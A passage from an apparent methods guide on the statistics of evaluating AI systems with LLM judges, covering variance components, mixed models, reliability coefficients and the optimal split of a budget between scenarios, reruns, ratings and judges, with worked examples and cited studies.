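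Likelihood methods use all the available ratings. They find the variance components that make the observed ratings most probable, usually assuming that each effect follows a normal distribution. Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the components because it treats the estimated overall average as if it were known exactly. With three judges, it in effect divides the squared differences between judges by three instead of two, so the judge component comes out about a third too low. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects this by using only the information that does not depend on the overall average. With complete, balanced data, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares, provided that none of those estimates is negative.

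Messing fits such models with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. For the pilot above, the model would be

score ~ 1 + (1 | scenario) + (1 | judge) + (1 | scenario:judge)

where each term in brackets asks for one variance component and the repeat component is whatever remains. REML also allows a cheaper pilot in which the judges rate only some of the rollouts twice. It doesn't repair gaps that depend on the missing scores themselves. If a judge refuses to rate the most harmful transcripts, for example, the remaining ratings will understate both the harm and the variation between scenarios.

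### Pass/fail results and NIST AI 800-3

Many safety evaluations record only whether a system misbehaved. Coding the verdicts as 0 and 1 and computing mean squares still gives usable variance components, but the repeat component averages over scenarios whose variance between runs differs widely. A scenario that provokes misbehaviour half the time has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between runs, while one that provokes it 2% of the time has a variance of about 0.02.

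*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) recommends a generalized linear mixed model for pass/fail data. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. In its basic form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. Difficulty varies randomly from question to question, and the model estimates how much.

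The report calls a system's expected score on a fixed set of questions its benchmark accuracy, and its expected score on all similar questions its generalized accuracy. In an extreme case, a system always misbehaves in 50 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 50. Its rate on these scenarios is exactly 50%, and rerunning them would not change it. The same 50% has a standard error of 5 points as an estimate for the wider population of scenarios, because a fresh sample of 100 could contain a different mix. The usual formula, s / √n, gives 5 points for both rates, which is right for the generalized rate but far too large for the benchmark rate.

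Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required extra assumptions. Those assumptions may suit science questions better than safety scenarios, because a bell-shaped distribution of difficulty will fit badly if most scenarios never provoke misbehaviour and a few nearly always do.

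The statistical model also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and one about formal fallacies. Results on the table task varied more from question to question, while results on the fallacy task varied more between attempts at the same question. Repeat runs would therefore improve the precision of the fallacy score more than that of the table score.

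A team needs to convert log-odds before using them to plan. Suppose the log-odds of misbehaviour average −3 across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 2. The typical scenario provokes misbehaviour about 5% of the time, but the average rate is about 13%, because a minority of very provocative scenarios raises it. The variance components are also on the log-odds scale, so the team cannot use them directly in a formula for error in percentage points. The simplest solution is to simulate the planned evaluation from the fitted model many times and see how much the rate varies.

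All three benchmarks have answer keys, so their analysis needs no judge component. A safety team would add a judge component and the judge's interactions, as Stanford AIMS Lab does for human and AI raters. The choice of scale may not change the advice in practice. In Messing's analysis of the MMLU results, differences between questions accounted for 72% of the variance on the ordinary scale and 71% on the log-odds scale.

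### Few judges, few systems and negative estimates

The worked example has 240 ratings, but its estimate of the judge component, 0.03, depends on the averages of just three judges. A standard 95% interval, calculated from two degrees of freedom, runs from about 0.007 to 1.2. More scenarios would barely narrow the interval, because they would only measure the same three judges more precisely. With ten judges and the same estimate, the upper limit would be about 0.1.

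The advice can still be sound when the estimate is this poor. In the example, adding a second judge reduces the error more than doubling the scenarios does whenever the judge component is greater than 0.10/40, or 0.0025. The whole interval lies above that value, so the team can be fairly confident that another judge would help more, but not about how large the remaining error would be. Messing runs a different check, repeating the analysis with each judge left out in turn. In the safety data, the judge-related share of the variance was 73% with all three judges and between 68% and 83% with any two, so no single judge produced the result. The check does not measure how judges outside the panel would have behaved.

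Using only a few wordings causes the same difficulty. In a simulation for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, each study used three wordings of the judge's instructions and 210 responses. The estimated wording component averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183 across studies.

Having few systems hurts reliability estimates most. Shin and Raudenbush complain that pilots rarely report any uncertainty for the reliability they predict, and give a formula for calculating it. Suppose three judges score five systems on a fixed set of scenarios and the estimated reliability of the average is 0.80. Their formula gives a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.98. With 21 systems, the interval would be 0.59 to 0.91. A pilot on five systems is therefore almost useless for showing that an evaluation meets a reliability standard, even if it measures the scenario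 and repeat components well.

Subtracting one mean square from another can also produce a negative variance estimate. If the judge mean square in the example had been 0.08 instead of 2.50, the judge component would have been (0.08 − 0.10) / 80 = −0.00025. Researchers usually set such estimates to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* does, following Brennan and Cronbach. REML software typically reports zero as well.

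A zero obtained in this way is weak evidence that judges agree. If the true judge component were 0.0025, enough for a single judge to add as much error as the choice of 40 scenarios, about 28% of pilots with 40 scenarios, three judges and two ratings would still give a negative estimate. When the judge mean square is 0.08, the upper limit of the interval is about 0.04, which is higher than the estimate in the original example. A team that gets a zero should therefore also make a plan using the upper limit, and keep a second judge if the two plans differ.

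Bayesian estimation avoids negative values by combining the data with a prior distribution, which describes the values that were plausible beforehand. It also gives a range instead of a single number. With only three judges, the prior strongly affects the estimates, so the team should check whether another reasonable prior would change its choice of design.

### Repeats that hide the judge's noise

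Repeat ratings measure a judge's inconsistency only if the judge generates each one anew. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models stored their answers and returned the stored copy when a request was repeated. At first, 99.8% of the sets of repeat ratings were byte-for-byte identical, and the estimated rerun noise was zero. Anand discovered the fault because the study logged an identifier for every response, and the repeats had the same identifiers.

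In the worked example, the repeat component would fall from 0.04 to zero and the interaction component would rise from 0.03 to 0.07, because each judge's random error on a rollout would now appear in both ratings. Predictions for designs with one rating per judge would stay correct, since they depend on the sum of the two components. But the judge would look perfectly consistent, and a second rating would wrongly appear to have no benefit.

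Setting the judge's temperature to zero can have a similar effect. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at zero the model picks the most probable word at each step. Messing notes that this can conceal a judge's uncertainty, because a judge that is almost evenly split between two verdicts may return the same one every time. The error on that rollout remains, but repeating the call no longer reveals it. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7 partly so that repeats would show this variation. A team that plans to run its judge at zero should still use zero in the pilot.

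Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Weng and colleagues ran all their judges at temperature zero, and between 0.7% and 6.8% of repeat verdict pairs disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate. Using six repeats instead of three changed these rates by no more than 0.4 percentage points, so a few repeats were enough to measure them.

A pilot also goes out of date when the judge changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. To detect unannounced changes, Sunkavalli also had each judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. This check revealed that a provider had withdrawn one model partway through.

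### Three coefficients that do not measure the judge

A team with no pilot might compute a reliability coefficient from verdicts it already has. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tests three coefficients that need only one round of scoring and no trusted labels. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked short science answers against lists of ten claims and decided whether each claim was present. The right verdicts were known because the answers were assembled from the claims. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

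**KR-20**, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, measures how consistently the items on a yes-or-no checklist rank the responses. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it could not distinguish this judge from a perfect one. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the responses differed in quality.

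**The dependability index, Φ(λ)**, is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. It can be mistaken for the probability of a correct pass/fail decision because both depend on the pass mark and run from 0 to 1. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge made the correct decision for 92.8% of answers, but the index was 0.60. For the error-free verdicts, the index was 0.54.

**Livingston–Lewis accuracy** treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list. It estimates the probability of a different event, namely that a pass or fail on the ten claims would agree with the result on the whole list. At the same pass mark, it was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the error-free verdicts, so the flawed judge scored higher than a perfect one would.

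The common cause is that a coefficient can't measure variation between judges when there is only one judge with one set of instructions. A crossed pilot supplies that variation, and trusted labels show how often the judge is wrong. In this experiment, the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so rewriting those five would be a sensible place to start.

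## The best split of a budget between scenarios, repeat runs and ratings

A pilot estimates how much error comes from each source. To plan the split, a team also needs to know what it costs to write a scenario, run the system on it and have a judge rate the result. A budget is well split when moving a dollar from one of these uses to another would not lower the error.

### How many ratings each scenario should get

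In the simplest case, a team measures one system with one judge and makes that judge part of the definition of the score, so the judge's leniency does not count as error. Each scenario costs c_s to write and run once, and each rating costs c_j. With n scenarios and r ratings of each rollout,

variance of the average = (scenario variance + rating noise / r) / n

The scenario variance here includes chance variation between rollouts. A budget B pays for n = B / (c_s + r × c_j) scenarios, so

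variance of the average = (scenario variance + rating noise / r) × (c_s + r × c_j) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on r. The term scenario variance × c_j × r grows with r, because money spent on ratings no longer buys scenarios. The term rating noise × c_s / r shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

r = √((c_s / c_j) × (rating noise / scenario variance))

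The budget has dropped out. In this case a richer team should buy more scenarios but the same number of ratings for each.

Suppose a scenario costs $5, a rating costs $0.05, the rating noise is 0.05 and the scenario variance is 0.20. Then r = √(100 × 0.25) = 5.

| Ratings per scenario | Scenarios for $1,000 | Variance of the average | Reduction from one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 0.00126 | – |
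| 2 | 196 | 0.00115 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 194 | 0.00112 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 190 | 0.00111 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 181 | 0.00113 | 10.3% |
| 20 | 166 | 0.00122 | 3.4% |

For the same $1,000, using five ratings instead of one reduces the variance by 12.5% and the standard error by about 6%. Most of that gain comes from the second and third ratings, and anything from three to ten ratings is almost as good as five. In such problems, the variance typically changes little near the optimum. Headrick and Zumbo (2005), in *On Optimizing Multi-Level Designs*, quote the statistician William Cochran's conclusion that a planner therefore needs only rough estimates of the variance ratios. Here, a pilot estimate of the rating noise that is wrong by a factor of two does little harm.

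When a developer scores conversations it has already logged, only the ratings cost money. In that case c_s is zero and the formula gives zero ratings per scenario, so the best feasible choice is one. Rating a new conversation instead of rating an old one again would reduce both kinds of error. In the example, a second rating per scenario is worth buying only when a scenario costs more than $0.40, which is eight times the cost of a rating.

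The same algebra shows when a costlier judge is worth its price. At the best r, the variance is

(√(scenario variance × c_s) + √(rating noise × c_j))² / B

so the judge affects the result only through its noise multiplied by its price. A judge with a fifth of the noise at ten times the price is a bad purchase, because five ratings from the cheap judge are equally precise and cost half as much. This holds only if the two judges have the same bias. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* treats a harder version of the problem, in which the team knows each judge's price but must learn, while spending, how noisy each judge is on each rollout.

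The number of ratings can also differ between rollouts. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives more ratings to rollouts whose scores vary more, to limit the largest error on any single rollout. For a team that wants only the average across rollouts, the best number of ratings is proportional to the standard deviation of a rollout's scores rather than their variance, so ratings are spread more evenly.

"Rating noise" in these formulas means only the part of the judge's error that repeat ratings average out. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between two answers, and varied the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. Randomness between identical calls made up 76% of the disagreement for a Qwen judge and 89% for GPT-OSS, but answer order was the largest source for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Five identical calls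 to either of those two would mostly repeat the same position preference, so the team would do better to split the five between both orders.

Lowering the judge's temperature doesn't avoid the problem. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, their measure of variation between calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but variation between prompt wordings rose from 0.011 to 0.054. At temperature 0, repeat ratings add almost no information, and the judge's verdicts depend more on the exact prompt.

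### More judges as the budget grows

The answer changes when a team compares two systems and wants a conclusion that holds for other judges. If k judges score every rollout, the error variance V of each system's average includes the system-by-judge term. Let B now be the budget per system, and c_s the cost of one scenario to each system's budget. Replacing n by B / (c_s + k × c_j) gives

V = (system-by-scenario + residual / k) × (c_s + k × c_j) / B + system-by-judge / k

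As before, one part of V grows in proportion to k and another shrinks in proportion to 1/k. They are equal when

k² = (residual × c_s + B × system-by-judge) / (system-by-scenario × c_j)

This time the formula depends on the budget, B. As B grows, extra scenarios reduce every source of error except the system-by-judge term, which becomes a larger share of the remaining error.

In the earlier worked example, the system-by-scenario component was 0.10, the system-by-judge component 0.002 and the residual 0.10. If a scenario costs $1 and a rating $0.10, then for budgets of $100 and $1,000

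k² = (0.10 × 1 + 100 × 0.002) / (0.10 × 0.1) = 30, so k = 5.5

k² = (0.10 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.002) / (0.10 × 0.1) = 210, so k = 14.5

The number of judges must be a whole number, so a fractional k has to be rounded. Headrick and Zumbo use a rule from 1951 that rounds k up only if k² is greater than the product of the whole numbers on either side of k. Here the values of k² are 30 and 210, which equal 5 × 6 and 14 × 15 exactly. Rounding up or down therefore gives the same V, and the team may as well use the smaller numbers, 5 and 14 judges.

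| Budget per system | Best number of judges | Scenarios | Share of money spent on ratings | MDE | MDE with one judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 | 66 | 33% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| $500 | 10 | 250 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| $1,000 | 14 | 416 | 58% | 0.08 | 0.19 |

A team that spends $1,000 per system on one judge and 909 scenarios can detect a difference as small as 0.19 points. With five judges and 66 scenarios, a team can detect the same difference for $100 per system. Without the system-by-judge term, k² would be 10 and the best number of judges would be three at any budget.

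The pilot will usually give a poor estimate of the system-by-judge component because it used few judges. This error has a limited effect because the best k depends only on the square root of that component. If the true value were 0.0005 instead of 0.002, the best number of judges for $1,000 would be 8, and using 14 would make the MDE about 5% larger than necessary. A more serious limitation is that the formula treats every added judge as an independent draw from the pool. A team may not find 14 capable judges whose preferences are independent, and several versions of one model would not meet that requirement.

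Even with the best split, a budget can be too small to answer the question. In one of Headrick and Zumbo's examples, a study with an initial budget of $12,500 needed $36,400 to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect of interest. In the table, detecting a difference of 0.10 points costs $500 per system with ten judges. With one judge, no budget is large enough, because the MDE never falls below 0.18.

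### The same problem with essays and raters

Psychometricians have already solved this problem for exams. *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources* (Sanders, Theunissen and Baas, 1989) derives the best number of questions and raters for a fixed sum of money. An earlier method by Woodward and Joe (1973) fixed the total number of observations instead. Sanders and colleagues objected that investigators are usually limited by money, time or expertise, and that a question and a rater do not cost the same. *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory* (Sanders, 1991) gives a shorter proof.

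In their example, each essay question costs $40, having one rater mark all the students' answers to a question costs $80, and the budget is $3,000. The person-by-question component is 3.421, the person-by-rater component is 1.140 and the residual is 11.850. The formula for k² above gives 3.8 raters, and with that many raters the budget covers 8.8 questions. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers would give nine questions and four raters, which would cost $3,240. Sanders and colleagues therefore searched the whole numbers around the solution with a branch-and-bound algorithm, which tries rounding each number up and down and drops any branch that exceeds the budget. The best affordable design has eight questions and four raters, costs $2,880 and has a reliability of 0.834. With only two numbers to choose, a team today can compute V for every affordable combination in a spreadsheet.

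Sanders and Eggen (1991), in *The Optimum Allocation Of Measurements In Balanced Random Effects Models*, also qualify the rule that one rating per scenario is best when only ratings cost money. They made questions free but still required every rater to mark every question. The best number of raters is then the square root of a product, the total number of ratings times the ratio of the person-by-rater component to the person-by-question component. For the same $3,000, nine questions with four raters and twelve questions with three raters tie, each with a reliability of 0.845. A single rater would be a poor choice because differences in how raters treat particular students would not average out.

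*Maximizing the Reliability of Marketing Measures Under Budget Constraints* (Marcoulides and Goldstein, 1992) extended the approach to designs with three sources of error and to tests that produce several scores. Its example is a questionnaire on brand loyalty, where the day people answered mattered more than the choice of questions. Asking ten questions once gave a reliability of 0.84, while asking five questions on three occasions gave 0.91 but required 15 answers per person instead of ten.

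*The Relationship between the Reliability and Cost of Performance Assessments* (Parkes, 2000) applied the method to a writing test. It used prices from a real testing programme, $1,725 to develop each essay prompt and $1.43 for each rating of an essay. Fifty students wrote four essays each, and three raters marked every essay. That design would have cost $7,808 and had a reliability of 0.75. The cheapest design to reach 0.80 used three prompts and nine raters and cost $7,156. It needed more than twice as many ratings per student, but dropping one prompt saved more than the extra ratings cost.

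Parkes's result depends on the small number of students. With 50 students, a prompt costs 24 times as much as having one rater mark all the answers to it. The original prices came from a programme with 30,000 students, where having one rater mark all the answers to a prompt would cost about $43,000, or 25 times as much as the prompt itself. With that many students, the best design would have more prompts and fewer raters. The same shift happens when a team runs one set of scenarios on many AI systems, because spreading the writing cost over all of them lowers c_s, which reduces the best number of judges.

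### The price of validating a new judge

So far, adding a judge has cost no more than adding a rating, but in practice the team must also write and test instructions for each new judge and check its scores against human ones. Sanders handles this case with a fixed charge per rater on top of the charge per rating. In the essay example, adding $80 per rater lowers the optimal number of raters from 3.8 to 3.3. The best whole-number design is then seven questions with four raters, but nine questions with three raters have practically the same reliability and cost $80 less.

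The charge can be much larger for an AI judge. Suppose validating a judge costs $400, or $200 for each of the two systems being compared, and the budget is $1,000 per system. With the components and prices used above, the designs compare as follows.

| Judges | Spent on validation, per system | Scenarios | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 727 | 0.19 |
| 2 | $400 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 3 | $600 | 307 | 0.13 |
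| 4 | $800 | 142 | 0.15 |

The best number of judges falls from 14 to 3. Spending three fifths of the money on validation is still worthwhile, even though it means giving up more than half of the scenarios. A team that expects to reuse the same judges can spread the validation cost over all its evaluations and afford more judges. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing money between cheap judge scores and human labels.

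Once the team has validated its judges, they do not all have to score every rollout. Suppose validation is free and the team has 15 judges. It can send each scenario to three of them, rotate the judges so that all 15 do equal work, and have the same three score both systems. The system-by-judge component is then still divided by 15, while the residual is divided by 3n. With $1,000 per system, the team can afford 769 scenarios and reach an MDE of 0.07, compared with 0.08 when all 15 judges score every one of 400 scenarios. Rotation also lets the team choose the number of ratings per scenario separately from the size of the panel, two decisions that the formula for k² combines. The team can use the simple square-root rule for the number of ratings and base the panel size on the cost of finding and validating judges.

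### Running the system again

A third use of the money is to run the system several times on each scenario. This averages out chance variation in the system's behaviour, which neither a better judge nor a second rating of the same rollout can do. Let writing a scenario cost c_w and each run cost c_r. With m runs per scenario and r ratings per run, the variance for one system and one named judge is

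(scenario variance + rollout variance / m + rating noise / (m × r)) / n

where the scenario variance no longer includes variation between rollouts. The general solution in Headrick and Zumbo applies the square-root rule at each level:

m = √((c_w / c_r) × (rollout variance / scenario variance))

r = √((c_r / c_j) × (rating noise / rollout variance))

In the first example, suppose the $5 per scenario is $4 for writing and $1 for running. Suppose also that the scenario variance of 0.20 is made up of 0.12 from real differences between scenarios and 0.08 from chance variation between runs. The formulas then give 1.6 runs per scenario and 3.5 ratings per run. The best whole-number design is two runs with three ratings each on 158 scenarios. Its variance is 3.6% lower than with one run rated five times, which is a small gain for the extra work.

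If a run is cheap compared with a rating, as it can be when an expensive judge rates a short answer, the formula gives a value of r below one. The team should then rate each run once and do a new run for each additional rating, because the new rating averages out both kinds of noise.

If writing new scenarios uses none of the budget, it is best to run each one once. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this for coding tasks that a program can rewrite into endless variants with the same meaning. When the total number of runs is fixed, the noise from differences between runs of the same variant stays the same however the runs are divided, but the noise from differences between variants falls with each variant added.

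Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Realized versus Population Reliability* and show how quickly repetition stops helping. If ρ is the share of the variance in single runs that comes from differences between prompts, then m runs on one prompt are worth m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) runs on different prompts, which never exceeds 1/ρ. They estimated ρ at 0.48 in a test of how consistently Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its preferred answers to AIME competition mathematics problems. At that value, even a thousand runs on one problem would measure the model's average consistency no better than about two runs on different problems.

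In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeat runs can narrow the confidence interval on code. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems and scored the results with the problem site's own tests. About 80% of the time, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so there was little chance variation to average out. Unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The researchers used a low temperature of 0.3, and these limits would be higher for a system whose results varied more between runs.

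With the ratio of components that Zhou and colleagues found, a second run per problem is worthwhile only when a new problem costs more than about seven runs. They used five runs, which would be best if a new problem cost as much as about 88 runs. They recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot, mainly to estimate the components, and spending the rest of the budget on more problems.

When a team can't add new tasks, reruns are most useful on the tasks with the least predictable results. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by GPT-6 agents, used 42 tasks. The researchers ran the 23 tasks that had varied most in eight earlier rounds on four layouts each, and the other 19 on one. This took 111 runs, and the overall score varied less than it did with three runs of every task, which took 126. Each task had the same weight in the average, however many times it was run. The gain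 applies to comparisons on these tasks and layouts, not to robot tasks in general.

### Why reruns help more when two systems face the same scenarios

Repeated runs seem a poor use of the budget in most of these results, but Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends them for most controlled comparisons of models. The conclusions differ because Zhou and colleagues calculated the gain for one model's score, while Wang studies the difference between two models that answer the same questions.

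Wang splits the variance of a model's score on a question into question noise (called data noise in the paper) and answer noise (prediction noise), which correspond to the scenario variance and rollout variance above. When a team subtracts one model's score from another's on each question,

variance of the difference = question noise in the difference + answer noise of A + answer noise of B

Pairing can make the question noise in the difference very small, but it doesn't affect answer noise, because the models' random variations are independent. After pairing, answer noise is often the largest part of the error, and averaging several answers per question reduces it.

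Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

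A simple model that Wang fits to such results explains the pattern. At 50% accuracy, a single answer has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.125 comes from the question and 0.125 from the randomness of the answer. Without pairing or averaging, the difference between two models has a variance of 0.50 per question and a standard error of √(0.50/164), or 5.5 points. Pairing removes the 0.25 due to questions, and averaging removes the 0.25 due to answers. Either step alone lowers the standard error to 3.9 points. Both together would eliminate it if every question were equally hard for both models, but real models differ a little, which leaves a standard error of one or two points.

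The table's last column contains significance thresholds. The corresponding MDEs are about 43% larger, at roughly 17 points for the weakest method and 3 to 6 for the strongest.

The gain is larger still for closely related models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error due to variation between answers was typically more than twice the standard error due to the choice of questions. It was about six times as large for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. In that case, averaging 36 answers per question would let a team detect differences about a quarter the size of those it could detect with one answer.

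Suppose a new question costs ten times as much as one more round of answers. Putting these ratios into the formula for m gives two as the best number of runs for one model's score on Zhou and colleagues' programming problems. For a paired comparison on MATH500, where the variance due to answers is about four times the variance due to questions, the best number is √(10 × 4), or about six. If new questions are free, one run each remains best even in a paired comparison. Public benchmarks have a fixed set of questions, such as HumanEval's 164 problems, so the budget can't buy more of them. This is why averaging over runs is so useful there.

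The balance between answer noise and question noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what code will do, Wang found that answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. A team should estimate both at the temperature it will use.

The estimate of question noise needs a correction when there are only a few answers per question. The average of a few answers still contains answer noise, which makes the questions look more variable than they are. When Wang drew five answers per question from the MATH500 data, the uncorrected estimate for a paired comparison was off by about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce the error. Subtracting the leftover answer noise corrects the estimate, as a pilot analysis does when it subtracts one mean square from another.

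All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. Two systems may differ more in which safety scenarios they fail than in which mathematics problems they get wrong. In that case, pairing cancels less of the question noise, so reruns help less. Reruns also don't reduce the system-by-judge term, which makes up nine tenths of V in the example with $1,000 per system and one judge.

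## Experiments that spent the same budget in different ways

The square-root rules predict how the error changes when a team trades scenarios for ratings. Researchers can test such predictions without running dozens of full evaluations. They draw many small studies of equal cost from a large set of ratings, or from a simulator that imitates one, and see which design works best. These experiments have led to conflicting advice, with one group recommending a single rating per item and another finding gains from as many as 100.

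### One rating for each translation

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) uses human ratings of machine translation. Fifteen systems translated 181 documents into German, and 13 systems translated them into Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and its score was calculated from their number and severity. Each translation was rated by three of these professionals, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese.

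The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings and measured how stable the rankings were. Their measure, the stable ranking probability, is the probability that a second study with the same design preserves the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first. About a dozen other measures of stability led to the same recommendations.

For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on each of half as many documents. To keep the comparison fair, Riley and colleagues drew new documents for every simulated study. Because they had only three ratings of each translation, doubly rated studies of the same documents would have shared more ratings than singly rated ones and looked more stable than they were.

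The formula for V, the error variance for comparing systems, gives the same answer. Halving the number of documents doubles the system-by-scenario term. The residual term stays the same because the total number of ratings does. The system-by-judge term also stays the same, because both designs used the same pool of raters, so a second rating per document added no new raters. The result may therefore not apply to a safety team that has been using one judge for everything, because its second rating can come from a second judge. In Anand's data, where every judge scored every item, adding a third judge stabilized rankings more than doubling the number of items.

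Riley and colleagues also found that, for the same budget, the German rankings were about twice as stable when one rater scored every system's translation of a document as when translations were assigned to raters without this grouping. Grouping helps because each rater's strictness cancels out when the systems are compared. When translations were not grouped, rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread recovered much of the lost stability.

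### Up to 100 responses for each comment

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion using seven datasets, most of them about offensive or abusive language. None of the datasets had enough ratings per item for the experiment, so the researchers built a simulator to imitate each one. For every item, it draws K human ratings and K responses from each of two systems. System A responds exactly as the human population does. System B's average response to each item is shifted up or down by a random amount.

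The simulator then tests whether A is significantly closer to the human ratings than B. With shifts of up to 0.1, the smallest budget that gave a significant result on a dataset of toxic comments was 2,000 responses, and the best way to spend it was 100 responses on each of 20 comments. On six of the seven datasets, 100 responses per item worked best for all three metrics. On the seventh, which contains hate speech, the best number was between 5 and 10. K counts the systems' responses as well as the human ratings, so increasing K adds both reruns and ratings.

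In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) show how much the metric matters. They used a similar simulator for categorical ratings, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and compared the same simulated systems using several metrics. Accuracy checks whether the system's most common answer to each item matches the humans' most common answer. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers. If 60% of people call a reply unsafe and 90% of the system's responses do, accuracy counts this as a match, while total variation measures the difference.

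| Data | Accuracy: smallest budget | Accuracy: best responses per item | Total variation: smallest budget | Total variation: best responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive language across cultures) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
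| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Each budget in the table is the smallest tested that gave a significant result. On DICES, the best design for accuracy had 1,000 conversations with one response each, while the best design for total variation had about six conversations with 80 responses each. The exception for accuracy is the set with 12 categories, where finding the most common answer can take many responses.

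Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend using more items to test agreement with the majority and more raters to capture the range of opinion. They also say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. That warning applies mainly to capturing the range of opinion, since one or two responses per item were best for accuracy on four of the five datasets.

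### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in what they count as the truth. Riley and colleagues treat disagreement between raters as noise that makes it harder to rank systems by quality. Homan and colleagues assume that a subjective question has no single right answer. For them, the truth about an item is the whole spread of human responses, which cannot be measured from a single response.

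How the metric is calculated also matters. Riley and colleagues average the scores, so a rating that is too high on one document offsets one that is too low on another. Homan and colleagues' main metric is the absolute error, the distance between a system's average response and the human average. Distances are never negative, so noise doesn't cancel between items, and it makes every system look worse and hides the differences between them.

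Suppose people rate items on a scale from 0 to 1, and ratings of the same item have a standard deviation of 0.3. System A's true average equals the human average on every item, while system B's is off by 0.1 on every item. Both systems' responses vary as much as the human ratings. The budget is 1,000 human ratings and 1,000 responses from each system.

| Design | A's measured error | B's measured error | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
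|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 response each | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 10 items, 100 responses each | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.015 |

With one response per item, noise hides B's real error, and the difference is smaller than its standard error. With 100 responses per item, the standard error is 50% larger, but the difference is seven times as large. Pandita and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. For total variation on DICES with a budget of 500 responses, the narrowest confidence interval came from seven responses per item, but the most significant result came from 80.

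Riley and colleagues' result favouring one rating per item applies to a team that reports an average severity or a rate of misbehaviour, provided only ratings cost money. Many ratings per item are worth buying when the team is studying how much raters disagree, for example to test whether a system recognizes which replies people disagree about.

Even then, ten items would rarely be enough for a safety evaluation. In both simulators, system B is at least slightly worse on nearly every item, so almost any handful of items can reveal the problem. But a system that misbehaves in 2% of scenarios would show no misbehaviour in 82% of samples of ten. The simulation can also stray far from a sensible design, as in the last row of the previous table, where collecting 240 responses per item on a budget of 250 leaves room for only one tweet. Pandita and colleagues did not test other ways system B might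 be worse, or check their designs on newly collected ratings, which they could not afford.

### When the same people rate everything

Both simulators also treat responses to different items as unrelated, as if no rater judged more than one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used the original DICES ratings, in which the same 123 people judged all 350 conversations. In one set of simulated studies, they drew new raters for every conversation, and in the other they drew one group of raters for all the conversations.

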